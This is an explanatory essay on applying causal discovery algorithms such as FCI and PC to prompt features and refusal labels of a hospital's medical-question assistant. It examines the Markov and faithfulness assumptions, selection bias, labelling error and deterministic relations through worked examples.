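# Whether the assumptions of causal discovery hold for the inputs and outputs of language models

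## Causal discovery and how a language model is fitted into it

Causal discovery is the attempt to work out what causes what from non-experimental data. An algorithm takes a table with one row per case and one column per variable, tests which columns are statistically independent of each other, and outputs a diagram of the causal relations that could have produced the pattern. Epidemiologists run such algorithms on data from cohort studies, and biologists run them on gene expression data, usually because an experiment would be too expensive or unethical.

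The same algorithms can run on a table about a language model. Each row is a prompt, most columns are prompt features (recorded properties of the prompt, such as its length), and the last column is the refusal label, which records a judgement on whether the reply declines the request. Whether the resulting diagram explains why the model refuses depends on two assumptions about how causal structure shows up in data, the Markov condition and faithfulness, and on having enough independent rows for the statistical tests. Statisticians worked out these requirements with patients and genes in mind. It is not obvious that the requirements also hold for a neural network, which computes its output from thousands of numbers by a fixed formula.

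In this example, a hospital runs an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Its staff have collected several thousand opening prompts and recorded three features of each: D, whether the prompt mentions a dose; P, whether the writer states a profession; and L, whether the prompt is long. They also recorded R, whether the assistant refused.

### From the writer to the refusal label

What happens between a person's question and the entry in column R is a chain, with the three features branching off early:

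```
writer's situation → prompt text → language model → reply → refusal label R
                          ↓
                       D, P, L
```

Someone with a particular job, worry and level of hurry writes a text. The assistant takes the text as input and produces a reply, usually with some randomness in the choice of words. A judge, which is either a second model or a keyword rule, then labels the reply as a refusal or not, and R is that label. D, P and L are notes that the staff make about the text, and the assistant doesn't receive them. An arrow from D to R in a causal graph is therefore shorthand for the claim that editing the text to mention a dose, while leaving the other recorded features alone, would change the chance of a refusal label. Such an arrow could also reflect a change in the reply's wording that changes the judge's label even though the assistant is just as helpful as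 before.

In the closest precedent for this set-up, *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) ran a discovery algorithm on human-readable features of images together with the output of a neural network that had classified them. One experiment used 3,538 photographs of birds, 26 attributes for each bird, and a network that sorted the photographs into nine groups. Over 50 resampled versions of the data, the algorithm most consistently identified wing shape and wing pattern as causes or possible causes of the network's answer. The network had received only pixels, and Sani and colleagues call their graph "an intentionally coarse approximation to the real prediction process". They assume that some simpler function of high-level features, plus noise, approximates the network's output, and that their data include only some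 of those features. Anyone who draws a graph over D, P, L and R needs the same assumption about the assistant.

### Causal graphs, interventions and separation

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B while the other variables in the graph are held fixed. The graphs discussed here have no cycles, so following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it.

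"Changing" here means an intervention, setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the usual definition: X has a causal effect on Y if there are two values x and x′ such that setting X to x gives Y a different distribution than setting X to x′. The distribution of Y can also differ between observed values of X when X has no causal effect on Y. Suppose the assistant refuses 20 per cent of the collected prompts that mention a dose and 5 per cent of the rest. If people who mention doses are often describing an emergency, and the assistant responds to emergencies by declining and giving a telephone number, then deleting the dose from those prompts might change nothing. The emergency, which the staff did not record, is a latent common cause of D and R, meaning an unmeasured variable that influences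 both.

To connect a graph with a table, one needs to know which independences the graph implies. Three small patterns settle it.

- In a chain, P → D → R, people who state a profession mention doses more often, and doses provoke refusals. P and R are associated, but among prompts that all mention a dose, P carries no further information about R.
- In a fork, D ← P → L, stating a profession goes with mentioning doses and with writing at length. D and L are associated until P is held fixed.
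- A collider, D → R ← P, behaves the other way round. Let the assistant refuse whenever a prompt mentions a dose or omits a profession, and let D and P be unrelated in the full table. Among refused prompts the two become related at once, since a refused prompt without a dose must be one without a profession.

A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in S. S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. This definition depends only on the graph's arrows.

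Two assumptions link the causal graph to the data. Under the Markov condition, if a set of variables S d-separates two variables in the graph, those two are independent given S in the data distribution. This means that once the values in S are known, learning one variable gives no further information about the other. If the true graph is P → D → R, then P and R must be independent given D in the population of prompts. Equivalently, if the graph leaves out no common cause, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes.

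Faithfulness is the converse: every conditional independence in the distribution comes from a d-separation in the graph. Without it, an independence between P and R given D would not justify deleting the edge between P and R, because the edge could exist despite the independence. The standard defence, given in *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012), is that the parameter values that violate faithfulness in linear or discrete models form a set of measure zero, so arrow strengths picked at random would almost never violate it. This defence is weaker for systems whose parameters were not picked at random. The known violations listed in *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) include two routes of influence that cancel exactly and variables that determine each other's values.

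### How FCI builds its graph

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) is the standard algorithm for tables that may be missing some common causes. It works by elimination, as illustrated below with the hospital's four variables.

FCI starts with the complete graph, which has all six possible edges and a circle at both ends of each. A circle means that the algorithm has not yet determined the mark at that end. FCI then tests each pair of variables for independence, first unconditionally, then given one other variable, then given two. Whenever a test shows independence, FCI deletes the edge and stores the set of variables that separated the pair. Suppose the tests on the hospital's table show that L and P are unconditionally independent, L and R are independent given D, and P and R are independent given D. FCI then deletes the edges between these three pairs, leaving L–D, P–D and D–R.

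FCI next identifies the colliders. L and P each share an edge with D but not with each other. If D were the middle of a chain or a fork, L and P would have been associated until D was held fixed. They were independent without conditioning on D, so D must be a collider, and FCI puts arrowheads at D on both edges, giving L ◦→ D ←◦ P. D is not a collider between L and R, because it was in the set that separated them.

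FCI next runs a second round of tests, which its older relative PC does not need because PC assumes that no common cause is missing. When all common causes are in the table, the direct causes of one of the two variables always suffice to separate a separable pair, so it is enough to search among neighbours. With latent common causes, the separating set may have to include variables further away. FCI therefore uses its provisional colliders to compile a wider list of candidates, tests again, erases all the marks and reorients the colliders. Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, give the full procedure in pseudocode. The second round takes a lot of computation. Four variables allow 24 distinct independence tests, because there are six pairs with four possible conditioning sets each, and twenty variables allow almost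 50 million. FCI skips most of these when the graph is sparse, but Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues (2012), in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables*, judged it infeasible for large graphs and proposed a faster relative, RFCI, whose output is sometimes slightly less informative.

The last stage replaces further circles by deduction alone. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2012) gives ten rules for this, R1 to R10 (the R here stands for rule), and reports a proof that, together with the collider step, they find every mark the independences determine. In small graphs, R1 replaces most of these circles. In the example, there is an arrowhead into D from L, no edge connects L and R, and D is not a collider between them. The edge between D and R therefore cannot also have an arrowhead at D, so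 it must leave D, and FCI writes D → R. Other rules prevent cycles or follow longer paths. R5 to R7 matter only if the table contains a selected subset of cases.

The output is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. It stands for all the causal graphs, with or without latent variables, that fit the same independences, and it shows the marks on which all of them agree. Andrews, Spirtes and Cooper (2020), in *On the Completeness of Causal Discovery in the Presence of Latent Confounding*, spell out how to read the arrows when there is no selection. For dose and refusal the readings are these:

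| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D → R | Mentioning a dose is a cause of refusal. |
| D ↔ R | Neither causes the other; a latent common cause links them. |
| D ◦→ R | Refusal does not cause the dose. The dose may cause refusal, or a latent common cause may link them, or both. |
| D ◦–◦ R | The two are linked, and the data settle nothing about direction. |
| no edge | Some set of recorded features, possibly empty, makes them independent. |

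"Cause" in the first row includes indirect causes, so an arrow in a PAG, unlike one in an ordinary causal graph, need not mean a direct effect. Suppose that stating a profession (P) affects refusal (R) only by making people mention doses (D), and that an unrecorded emergency influences both D and R. If D is not held fixed, P and R are associated through the chain P → D → R. If D is held fixed, they are still associated, because D is a collider between P and the emergency. No set of recorded variables separates them, so FCI keeps an edge between P and R even though P has no direct effect on R. Zhang also notes that an arrow does not rule out a latent common cause in addition to the causal effect.

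All these guarantees hold for an idealised FCI with perfect information about which variables are independent. A real run relies instead on statistical tests on a finite number of prompts, and one wrong test result early on can change marks elsewhere in the graph.

### A refusal cannot cause the prompt

The hospital's staff know that the writer finishes an opening prompt before the assistant replies, so R cannot influence D, P or L. The independences do not contain this information. Methodologists call it tiered background knowledge, meaning that the variables fall into ordered groups and nothing in a later group causes anything in an earlier one. The same ordering does not carry over to later turns, since people rephrase after a refusal.

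Bang and Didelez show two uses for knowing that refusal (R) comes after the features. First, it reduces the number of tests. If any set separates two features, then some set without R does, so FCI never has to condition on refusal when it tests whether dose and profession are independent. On finite data, each skipped test removes a chance of error. Second, it puts an arrowhead at R on any edge between a feature and refusal, so D ◦–◦ R becomes D ◦→ R.

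The circle at D stays, because knowing that refusal comes after the dose only rules out that refusal affects the dose. The dose may still affect refusal, or a latent common cause may affect both. Bang and Didelez prove that FCI with such knowledge is sound, meaning that it adds no false marks if the knowledge is right and the tests are perfect. It is an open question whether it is also complete or whether further rules could determine more marks.

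Andrews and colleagues proved completeness for a stronger kind of tier. By their definition, a variable in an earlier group either causes a given variable in a later group or has no edge to it, which excludes latent common causes across groups. Applying this definition to prompts and refusals would assume the answer, because every feature still linked to refusal after the tests would be treated as a cause by assumption.

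### What a definite arrow from dose to refusal requires

The usual way to remove the circle at D is R1, but its conditions are demanding. Another variable must have an arrowhead into D and be independent of R given a set that includes D. In plain terms, the table must contain a variable that is linked to the mention of a dose, is known not to be an effect of it, and is not linked to refusal once the mention of a dose (and perhaps other features) is held fixed.

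The three independences used to illustrate FCI meet this demand exactly. Mani and colleagues call the pattern a Y structure: two independent variables, L and P, both point into a third, D, which points to a fourth, R. They show that in a Y structure D causes R and the two have no latent common cause. The argument again relies on colliders. If an unrecorded emergency caused both D and R, D would be a collider between L and the emergency, and holding D fixed would link L to R. The tests showed no such link. The pattern is much less informative about L and P, because the arrows from either into D could come from latent common causes.

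FCI can reach the same conclusion under some departures from this pattern. If the assistant also reacts to professions directly, P and R stay associated whatever is held fixed. L is still independent of P, and L is now independent of R given D and P together. FCI still finds the collider at D and concludes D → R. Mani and colleagues call this a near-Y and say it also supports a causal claim, though they left the formal proof for later.

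It fails if L and P are associated, which is likely in real prompts because stating a profession takes words. Suppose all three features are associated with one another whatever is held fixed, and L is independent of R given D and P. FCI then deletes only one of the six edges, the one between L and R, and finds no collider. With the background knowledge added, the result is D ◦→ R and P ◦→ R, which means that D and P are each only possible causes of R. A stronger conclusion would not be justified, because two different assistants would produce the same independences. One refuses because of doses. The other ignores doses and reacts to emergencies, but people in emergencies happen to mention doses, and mentioning a dose makes a prompt longer. Neither more prompts nor better independence tests would distinguish the two.

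Because D, P and L are all read from the same text, we should expect features to be associated, and independent pairs like L and P in the first illustration will be rare. Even when a pair is independent, both features have to be linked to D.

The requirement of an arrowhead into D is only a rule of thumb, because R1 is not the only rule that can orient D → R. Zhang's ninth rule can do so without such an arrowhead. Suppose dose and length are independent given profession, profession and refusal are independent given dose and length, and all other pairs stay associated. The remaining edges form the ring D–P–L–R–D. D is not a collider between P and R, so at least one of its two edges leaves D. If that edge goes to R, dose causes refusal directly. If it goes to P, dose causes refusal through P and L, because neither P nor L is a collider and the arrows must therefore continue from P to L and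 from L to R. FCI can write D → R in either case. Unlike the arrow in a Y, this one does not rule out that dose and refusal also share a latent common cause. The ring also still requires a feature that is linked to D but not directly to refusal.

An easier way to get an arrowhead into D is to add a randomized variable that influences it. Suppose the hospital shows a randomly chosen half of its users an entry form with a field for the dose, and adds a column C for who saw the form. Nothing a user writes can influence C. If C is associated with R, and independent of R given D, these three variables are enough to conclude that D causes R, that the two share no latent common cause, and that the refusal rates observed with and without a dose are the ones an intervention would produce. This pattern is called Local Causal Discovery. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) treats assigned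 variables like C as ordinary columns in a pooled table and looks for the pattern there. The form must affect R only through the dose. If it also makes people write more, and length affects whether the assistant refuses, C stays associated with R given D, and length has to go into the conditioning set too.

Selection invalidates the three-variable version. Suppose the staff kept only conversations that users had rated, and that both the form (C) and a refusal (R) make users more likely to leave a rating. C and R are then related within the kept rows for reasons that have nothing to do with doses. Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022), in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, searched exhaustively through the possible graphs and found that under selection no pattern of independences among three variables establishes a cause, even with a column like C, but that Y structures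 remain valid. They knew of no general procedure for reading causes off FCI's full output under selection, although the algorithm itself allows for selection. Zhang reads an arrow D → R in that case as meaning roughly that D causes either R or the selection.

### Other algorithms, and two neighbouring topics

PC, which is older than FCI, uses the same elimination and collider steps but assumes that the table includes every common cause. In the hospital example, this rules out the emergency as an unrecorded common cause, which lets PC orient more arrows. Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead of running a sequence of tests. The best known, Greedy Equivalence Search, adds edges one at a time as long as a score improves, then removes edges in the same way. A common score, as Hasan and colleagues give it, is −2 log 𝓛 + k log n, where 𝓛 is the likelihood of the data under the graph,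 k the number of parameters and n the number of rows; lower is better. Mani and colleagues see an advantage in scoring whole graphs, because a single test in PC or FCI can remove an edge even if the rest of the graph then fits badly, while a score weighs all the independences together. Gradient-based methods such as NOTEARS put the strengths of all possible arrows among d variables into a matrix W and adjust them by continuous optimisation, under the constraint tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0, which holds exactly when the graph has no cycles. In their standard forms, Greedy Equivalence Search and NOTEARS, like PC, assume that no common cause is missing. FCI does not, which is the main reason to prefer it for prompts, where the recorded features are always a small part of what the text contains.

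In research on language models, "faithfulness" usually describes a model's stated reasoning, which is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. In work on explanation methods, it describes how closely a simple stand-in model imitates a complicated one. Neither meaning bears on the faithfulness condition that FCI needs. The table of D, P, L and R can satisfy or violate that condition whether or not the assistant gives accurate reasons for its refusals.

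Language models are also used to supply background knowledge for causal discovery. A researcher with a table of data on smoking and lung disease may ask a model which variables are likely to cause which, then give the answers to the algorithm, much as epidemiologists draw on experts. The resulting graph describes lung disease, not the model. Running FCI on the hospital's prompts is different because the data come from the assistant's own behaviour. Asking the assistant why it refuses would not replace this analysis, because the answer would be one more reply rather than a measurement of how refusals vary with the prompt.

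## Whether features of a prompt satisfy the Markov condition

The Markov condition implies independence only between variables that the graph separates, so it matters which common causes the table leaves out. The hospital's table leaves out the text of the prompt. The staff read D (dose), P (profession) and L (length) off the finished text, and the assistant answers the same text. The text therefore influences all four columns, while the columns don't influence one another.

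### The text as a common cause

What FCI should return for such a table follows from the definitions. It is a derivation, not an empirical finding.

Let X be the text, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ be the rules for reading the features, so that D = h₁(X), P = h₂(X) and L = h₃(X). The refusal label R depends on X and on the randomness in the reply. The causal graph is a star:

```
   D     P
    ↖   ↗
      X
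    ↙   ↘
   L     R
```

There is no arrow from D to R. If a clerk changed an entry in column D, the assistant's reply would stay the same.

The Markov condition holds in this graph as long as X is one of the variables, but the table has no column for X. The only path between D and R, for example, is the fork D ← X → R, and only X can block it. The same is true of the other five pairs, so no set of recorded columns separates any two of the four variables. If the data are also faithful to the star, every independence test should show a dependence. FCI then deletes no edges, and with every edge in place it finds no colliders. Knowing that R comes last only adds arrowheads at R. The result is a complete graph in which every feature is a possible but not a definite cause of refusal. Recording more features adds nodes to this graph without making it sparser.

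Real graphs are often sparser. In the bird photographs, Sani and colleagues found that most features had no stable link to the network's answer. To explain a missing edge, we can write down what it requires. Let r(X) be the probability that the assistant refuses text X. Since R is binary, L and R are independent given D exactly when long and short prompts with the same value of D have the same average r(X).

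The averages can agree by coincidence, or a weak test can miss a difference between them. A feature can also drop out because another feature fixes its value. In any of these cases, we learn little about why the assistant refuses. The graph is informative only if the star is too simple, either because r(X) depends on the text through a few properties or because someone chose the features before writing the text.

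### If refusal depends on a few properties of the text

Sani and colleagues take the first option. They write their simpler function of high-level features as g(Z₁, …, Zₛ, ε), where each Z is a property of the input and ε is independent noise, and assume that the properties and the output together satisfy the Markov condition. If g depends on the dose but not the length, and the table includes every property g depends on, then length and refusal are independent given the other recorded properties, and FCI correctly deletes the edge between them.

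This assumption is strong because it implies that two texts with the same values of Z₁ to Zₛ have the same chance of a refusal. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) makes this requirement precise by putting two inputs in the same causal class if presenting either one produces the same distribution of outputs. The variable that records an input's class is then a cause in the full sense, because the output distribution is the same whichever member of the class an experimenter picks. When the output is only a refusal label, the class of a text is its refusal probability r(X).

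For D, P and L to be enough, all texts with the same three values would have to fall into one class. With three yes-or-no features, the assistant could then have at most eight different refusal probabilities. That is hard to believe, because "Is 400 mg of ibuprofen safe with food?" and "Would 400 units of insulin kill my neighbour?" have the same three values. Both are short, mention a dose and don't state a profession. The hospital can check this by sending two such prompts a hundred times each and comparing the refusal rates.

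FCI may still work when the check fails, because it allows unrecorded properties. If the assistant also reacts to hostile intent, and hostile intent is associated with mentioning doses, then hostile intent is a latent common cause of D and R, like the emergency in the earlier example. Unrecorded properties that are unrelated to the recorded ones act as noise. Refusal depending on many unrecorded properties that are associated with every recorded one is a problem, because the graph then becomes the star again.

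Chalupka and colleagues learn the relevant properties instead of guessing them. In a simulated neuroscience experiment, they showed a population of artificial neurons 10,000 images, split equally among those with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or only noise. Their algorithm grouped the images by the responses they produced. It recovered the four classes and ignored where the bars were. The algorithm needs experimental data, with inputs chosen by the experimenter, because in their general setting something unmeasured may influence both input and output. Sani and colleagues point out that this can't happen when a network computes its output from the input alone. For whole inputs, observing and intervening then give the same answer. The same is true of a fixed assistant and whole opening prompts. Confounding arises only when a column describes part of the text, because the rest of the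 text varies with it. Sani and colleagues also found that learned classes of this kind don't come with labels that people can interpret.

*Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model to propose features of texts and a second model to label every text with them. A causal discovery algorithm such as FCI then keeps the features that help to predict the outcome. The procedure next finds the group of texts whose outcomes the current features predict worst, and asks for further features. It aims to find a set of features W such that the outcome is independent of the text given W. The three hospital features fail this condition when the outcome is refusal.

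Their running example is a set of apple reviews and the scores that came with them. An apple's taste influences both the review and the score, and the review only reports the taste. A feature such as sweetness therefore exists outside the text and can be a cause in the ordinary sense. In the hospital's example, by contrast, the assistant responds to the text itself when it refuses.

### If someone chose the features before writing

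The second way out changes how the prompts come about. Suppose the staff toss coins to decide whether a prompt should mention a dose, state a profession and be long, and then have a person or a language model write a text to match. Call the chosen settings D₀, P₀ and L₀. The graph is now:

```
D₀, P₀, L₀ → X → R
```

The text lies between the settings and the refusal and is no longer a common cause of them. Leaving out an intermediate variable does not violate the Markov condition; the path D₀ → X → R becomes an arrow D₀ → R. Because coin flips determined the settings, any association between D₀ and R is due to the effect of D₀ on R.

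This requires the table to hold the settings, not features that someone reads off the texts afterwards. The writer must not receive other information that varies with the settings, such as a different example text for each. Nobody may discard texts because of how they turned out, which rules out the common step of filtering generated prompts for quality. The arrow describes the effect of the instruction to mention a dose, including whatever else the writer changes in following it. For example, a language model given this instruction may also write in a more clinical tone.

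Prompts from real users fit this picture loosely. We can treat D as the user's decision to mention a dose, which is a real cause of the text. An emergency that affects both this decision and the rest of the message is then a latent common cause, which FCI can represent. I would treat P the same way, since people usually state or omit their profession on purpose.

It is less plausible for L, because few people decide how long a message should be. The length mostly results from what they want to write.

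### Features that share the same words

Suppose the staff add a column S for the number of steps a prompt asks about. Each step takes words, so S is associated with the prompt's length, L. Those words are part of the length, so the steps don't cause it in the way that a drug causes a side effect.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows how such overlaps affect a causal graph. He starts with the positions a and b of two unrelated particles, each with variance 1, and describes the same system by 2a + b and a + 2b. The new variables have variance 5 and covariance 4, so their correlation is 0.8. Neither causes the other, and they have no common cause, since a and b are parts of the new variables. FCI will still draw an edge between them. Such an edge is usually read as causation, a latent common cause or selection, but this one comes from overlap in meaning.

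The choice of variables also affects what an intervention changes. Moving only the first particle changes both of Spirtes's new variables, and changing only one new variable means moving both particles. Similarly, if a prompt has four steps of 20 words each and 40 words of background, adding a fifth 20-word step while keeping the length at 120 words means cutting half the background. If the cut words gave the harmless reason for asking, the assistant may refuse because that reason is gone. An arrow from S to R with L held fixed would describe this double edit, which is probably not what the staff meant. They can avoid the problem by recording the number of words outside the steps instead of the total length.

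### Many ways to make a prompt formal

An arrow from a feature to refusal describes an edit to that feature, but an editor can change some features in many ways. For example, they can make a prompt more formal by removing slang, using clinical terms or adding a job title, and the assistant may react differently to each.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use cholesterol to illustrate the problem. Total cholesterol is the sum of HDL, which prevents heart disease in their example, and LDL, which causes it. Setting the total to "medium" can mean low HDL and high LDL, which gives a heart disease risk of 0.8, or high HDL and low LDL, which gives 0.1. Medium total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease. A randomized trial would still produce a single estimate, and the results wouldn't show that it depended on the drug used.

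The ambiguity also undermines conclusions that FCI normally supports. Suppose HDL influences one further disease and LDL another, and the table contains both diseases and total cholesterol, but not HDL or LDL. The two diseases are independent and both are associated with the total, so FCI puts arrowheads at the total, which normally means that total cholesterol causes neither disease. But changing the total by changing HDL does affect the first disease. Spirtes and Scheines therefore replace "no effect" with "can't tell". Similarly, an arrowhead at formality wouldn't establish that making a prompt more formal doesn't change its other features.

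In a second version of the example, the risk depends only on the total, so every way of reaching "medium" gives a risk of 0.3. The effect is now definite, and setting the total to a given level would produce the risk observed at that level. However, this version violates faithfulness. HDL and LDL both influence heart disease but are independent of it given the total. The graph does not imply this independence, which holds only because the numbers happen to match. Spirtes and Scheines have to weaken the faithfulness assumption to allow such cases. The star graph needs the same exception. If refusal depends on the text only through the dose, then length and refusal are independent given the dose, although the graph does not imply this. An informative graph over features therefore relies on an independence that would violate faithfulness at the level of the text.

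Researchers have looked for general conditions under which a single number can stand in for many details. According to *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), grouping variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives an exact result for averages over many units, each of which affects only its own outcome. If an experimenter may change the units in any way, setting the average has a definite effect only when all units respond equally. If the experimenter may only shift all units by the same amount, the effect is always definite and equals a weighted average of the individual effects. For a prompt's formality, this suggests fixing an editing rule in advance, which makes the effect definite but specific to that rule.

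It does not work to define "making a prompt formal" as replacing it with a randomly chosen formal prompt from the collection. The effect would then be definite, because it would equal the observed difference in refusal rates. But *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains that if an intervention amounts to waiting until the right value turns up naturally, a confounded association counts as an effect even when none of the components influences the outcome.

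Summaries can also create edges between other variables. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, give an example with two independent components, a and b, and two further variables that each equal a + 2b plus their own noise. The two further variables are independent given a and b, but not given only the sum a + b. If all the components and noise terms have variance 1, their correlation given the sum is one third. Suppose a is the amount of clinical vocabulary in a prompt, b is the amount of polite phrasing, and the formality score is a + b. If length and refusal both depend more on phrasing than on vocabulary, FCI will keep an edge between length and refusal that it would delete if the table contained a and b separately.

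A summary can also hide a dependence, if it weights the components so that their associations with another variable cancel. Ninad and colleagues call a summary valid if it neither adds nor removes independences. Simple sums are sometimes valid. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) proves that a conditional independence still holds after summing over samples when every sample follows the same linear relations. Different markers of formality are unlikely to all follow the same relations.

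Ninad and colleagues also defend a more modest use of summaries. They argue that a discovery algorithm can include total cholesterol if we read the result as a statement about the pair of HDL and LDL. Similarly, an edge between formality and refusal would mean that something among the formality markers is linked to refusal. That is useful for deciding what to test next, but not for deciding what to change in a prompt.

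### Selected prompts and pooled models

The Markov condition describes a population, and the rows of a table may come from a different population than the one of interest. For instance, researchers who study refusals often balance their data so that half of the prompts are ones the assistant refused. Suppose that half of all prompts mention a dose, half mention a profession, and the two features are independent. Suppose also that the assistant refuses 30 per cent of prompts that mention a dose without a profession and 2 per cent of all others, or 9 per cent overall. Balancing the data then creates an association between the two features, with a dose mentioned in 76 per cent of the prompts without a profession and 50 per cent of those with one.

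FCI can represent such a link by an edge with tails at both ends, but allowing for selection means its other arrows support weaker conclusions. It is better to avoid the problem by keeping the refusal rate as it was. If a provider removed flagged prompts before the hospital received the data, the staff can't undo the selection, so they have to run FCI with selection allowed.

Pooling several models or versions can also make a feature of the prompt and the output dependent when they are independent within each version. Suppose the hospital replaced its assistant halfway through. The old version refused 20 per cent of prompts and the new one refuses 5 per cent, whether or not the prompt mentions a dose. In the first half, 60 per cent of prompts mentioned a dose, but only 20 per cent did in the second half, perhaps because a new leaflet answered the most common questions. In the pooled table,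 the refusal rate is about 16 per cent for prompts with a dose and 10 per cent for the rest. The date is a common cause, since it determines the version and is linked to what people ask. FCI can represent it as a latent common cause, but adding a column for the version is better, because dose and refusal are independent given the version and the edge between them is removed.

Versions that refuse for different reasons are harder to deal with. If the old version reacted to doses and the new one reacts to length, the pooled graph can have arrows from both to refusal, although neither version uses both. Spirtes notes that the units in a population can follow different equations under certain assumptions, and that an arrow in the population's graph implies only that some units have it. FCI has no mark to show that an arrow exists only in the new version. Adding a version column can show that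 the version matters for refusal, but not which arrows belong to which version. Separate graphs for each version show this, but each graph is then based on fewer prompts.

### Errors in the labels

A rule or a language model fills in the column for doses, and what it records may differ from the property the assistant reacts to. For example, a rule that searches for a number followed by "mg" misses "half a tablet". Even a small share of such errors can add false edges to the inferred causal graph, as a worked example shows.

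Take a chain A → Z → R, in which Z is whether a prompt really mentions a dose and A is some other feature. Half of the prompts have Z = 1. A and R each equal 1 with probability 0.8 when Z = 1 and with probability 0.2 when Z = 0. Given Z, they are independent, so FCI should delete the edge between A and R. But the table contains only a label for Z, which is right 90 per cent of the time. Among prompts with the label 1:

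- Z really is 1 with probability 0.9.
- A = 1 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and so has R = 1.
- A and R both equal 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.58.
- The covariance is 0.58 − 0.74² = 0.0324, and dividing by the variance, 0.74 × 0.26, gives a correlation of 0.168.

The result for the label 0 is the same by symmetry. Without holding anything fixed, A and R have a correlation of 0.36, so holding the label fixed removes only about half of it. The group of prompts with a given label, or stratum, needs about 280 members for a test at the 5 per cent level to detect the remaining correlation with 80 per cent power. A formula that Liu and colleagues derive for normally distributed data gives nearly the same number, 275. Better labels help, but they don't remove the problem:

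| Accuracy of the label | Correlation left between A and R | Prompts per stratum for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.168 | 280 |
| 95% | 0.097 | 840 |
| 97% | 0.061 | 2,100 |
| 99% | 0.022 | 16,500 |

Collecting more prompts makes matters worse, because a larger table makes FCI more certain to keep the false edge.

Blom, Klimovskaia and colleagues (2018), in *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery*, prove a general version of this for random errors. A label with such errors is an effect of the true variable and influences nothing, so holding it fixed can't block a path. If two variables are associated but become independent given an imperfect label, faithfulness must have failed. The same is true in the star graph, because features read off a text also influence nothing and so can't block a path.

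Blom and colleagues also show that measurement error can reverse an inferred arrow. They consider a chain of three continuous variables with 100 observations. Once error accounts for more than about 30 per cent of the variance of the middle measurement, the first variable appears independent of that measurement given the last variable in a standard test. Local Causal Discovery would then draw an arrow from the last variable to the middle one. Because refusal comes last, the hospital's staff can rule out a reversed arrow from refusal to a feature, but they can't rule out reversed arrows between features.

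Liu and colleagues assume that labelling preserves all conditional independences. They acknowledge that a poor labelling model would violate this assumption, and report that the models they tested label accurately. The table suggests that even 97 per cent accuracy can be too low, since a few thousand prompts are then enough to produce a false edge in this example.

Errors in the refusal label are less dangerous. FCI never has to hold R fixed when it tests two features, so random errors in R weaken associations without creating new ones. But if the judge's mistakes depend on the prompt, for example because it mislabels replies to long prompts, then the label does depend on length. FCI will correctly report a link between the two, even though that link has nothing to do with the assistant's willingness to help. Errors shared by several feature labels can also link those features, as when one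 language model misunderstands a text and then labels all its features.

The staff can measure the error rate by hand-labelling a random sample of prompts. For continuous variables, Blom and colleagues note that one can subtract a known error variance from the covariances before testing. If the variance is unknown, they derive an upper bound for it from groups of four measured variables that meet certain conditions. Their tests can then return "unknown" as well as "dependent" or "independent". For yes-or-no features, the hand-labelled sample allows a similar correction because it shows how often each label is wrong and whether the mistakes depend on the other columns.

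## Deterministic relations and the randomness of replies

Labelling errors weaken the link between a column and the property it records. Some columns have the opposite problem. If the hospital's staff record both which drug a prompt names and whether that drug is an opioid, the first entry fixes the second. A deterministic relation like this can make FCI delete edges that belong in the graph. One might expect the same damage from a language model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but that case is different. "Determinism" can refer to any of four situations:

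| What fixes what | Example | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Features fix another feature | The drug's name fixes whether it is an opioid; two word counts fix their total. | FCI can delete true edges. |
| A template fixes features | Every prompt built from "Can I take [amount] of [drug]?" mentions a dose. | Nothing can be compared within a template. |
| The whole prompt fixes the reply | The assistant always picks the most probable next word (greedy decoding). | None, if the table has only coarse features. |
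| A few features almost fix the refusal | The assistant declines nearly every prompt about an opioid dose. | Few rows carry information. |

### How an exact relation deletes a true edge

Let N be the drug that a prompt names and O whether it is an opioid. Suppose the staff have 1,000 prompts about each of ibuprofen, paracetamol, morphine and oxycodone. The assistant refuses 30 per cent of the prompts about either opioid and 5 per cent of the rest. The drug then affects refusal (R) only through its class, and the graph is N → O → R.

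PC starts with all three edges, and no pair is unconditionally independent. The two opioids share one refusal rate and the other two drugs share another, so N and R are independent given O, and PC correctly deletes the edge between them. PC also tests O and R given N. Every prompt about morphine is about an opioid, so O doesn't vary among these prompts, and the same is true for each of the other drugs. O and R are therefore independent given N, and PC deletes the true edge between them. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes the same double deletion for a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is a function of X.

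Only the edge between N and O remains. This graph implies that opioid status and refusal are unrelated, although the refusal rates are 30 and 5 per cent. FCI produces the same error because it deletes edges by the same rule and never restores them. As *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes, FCI still assumes faithfulness, which fails here. If the refusal label has no edges despite a strong association in the raw table, the staff should look for an exact relation among the features.

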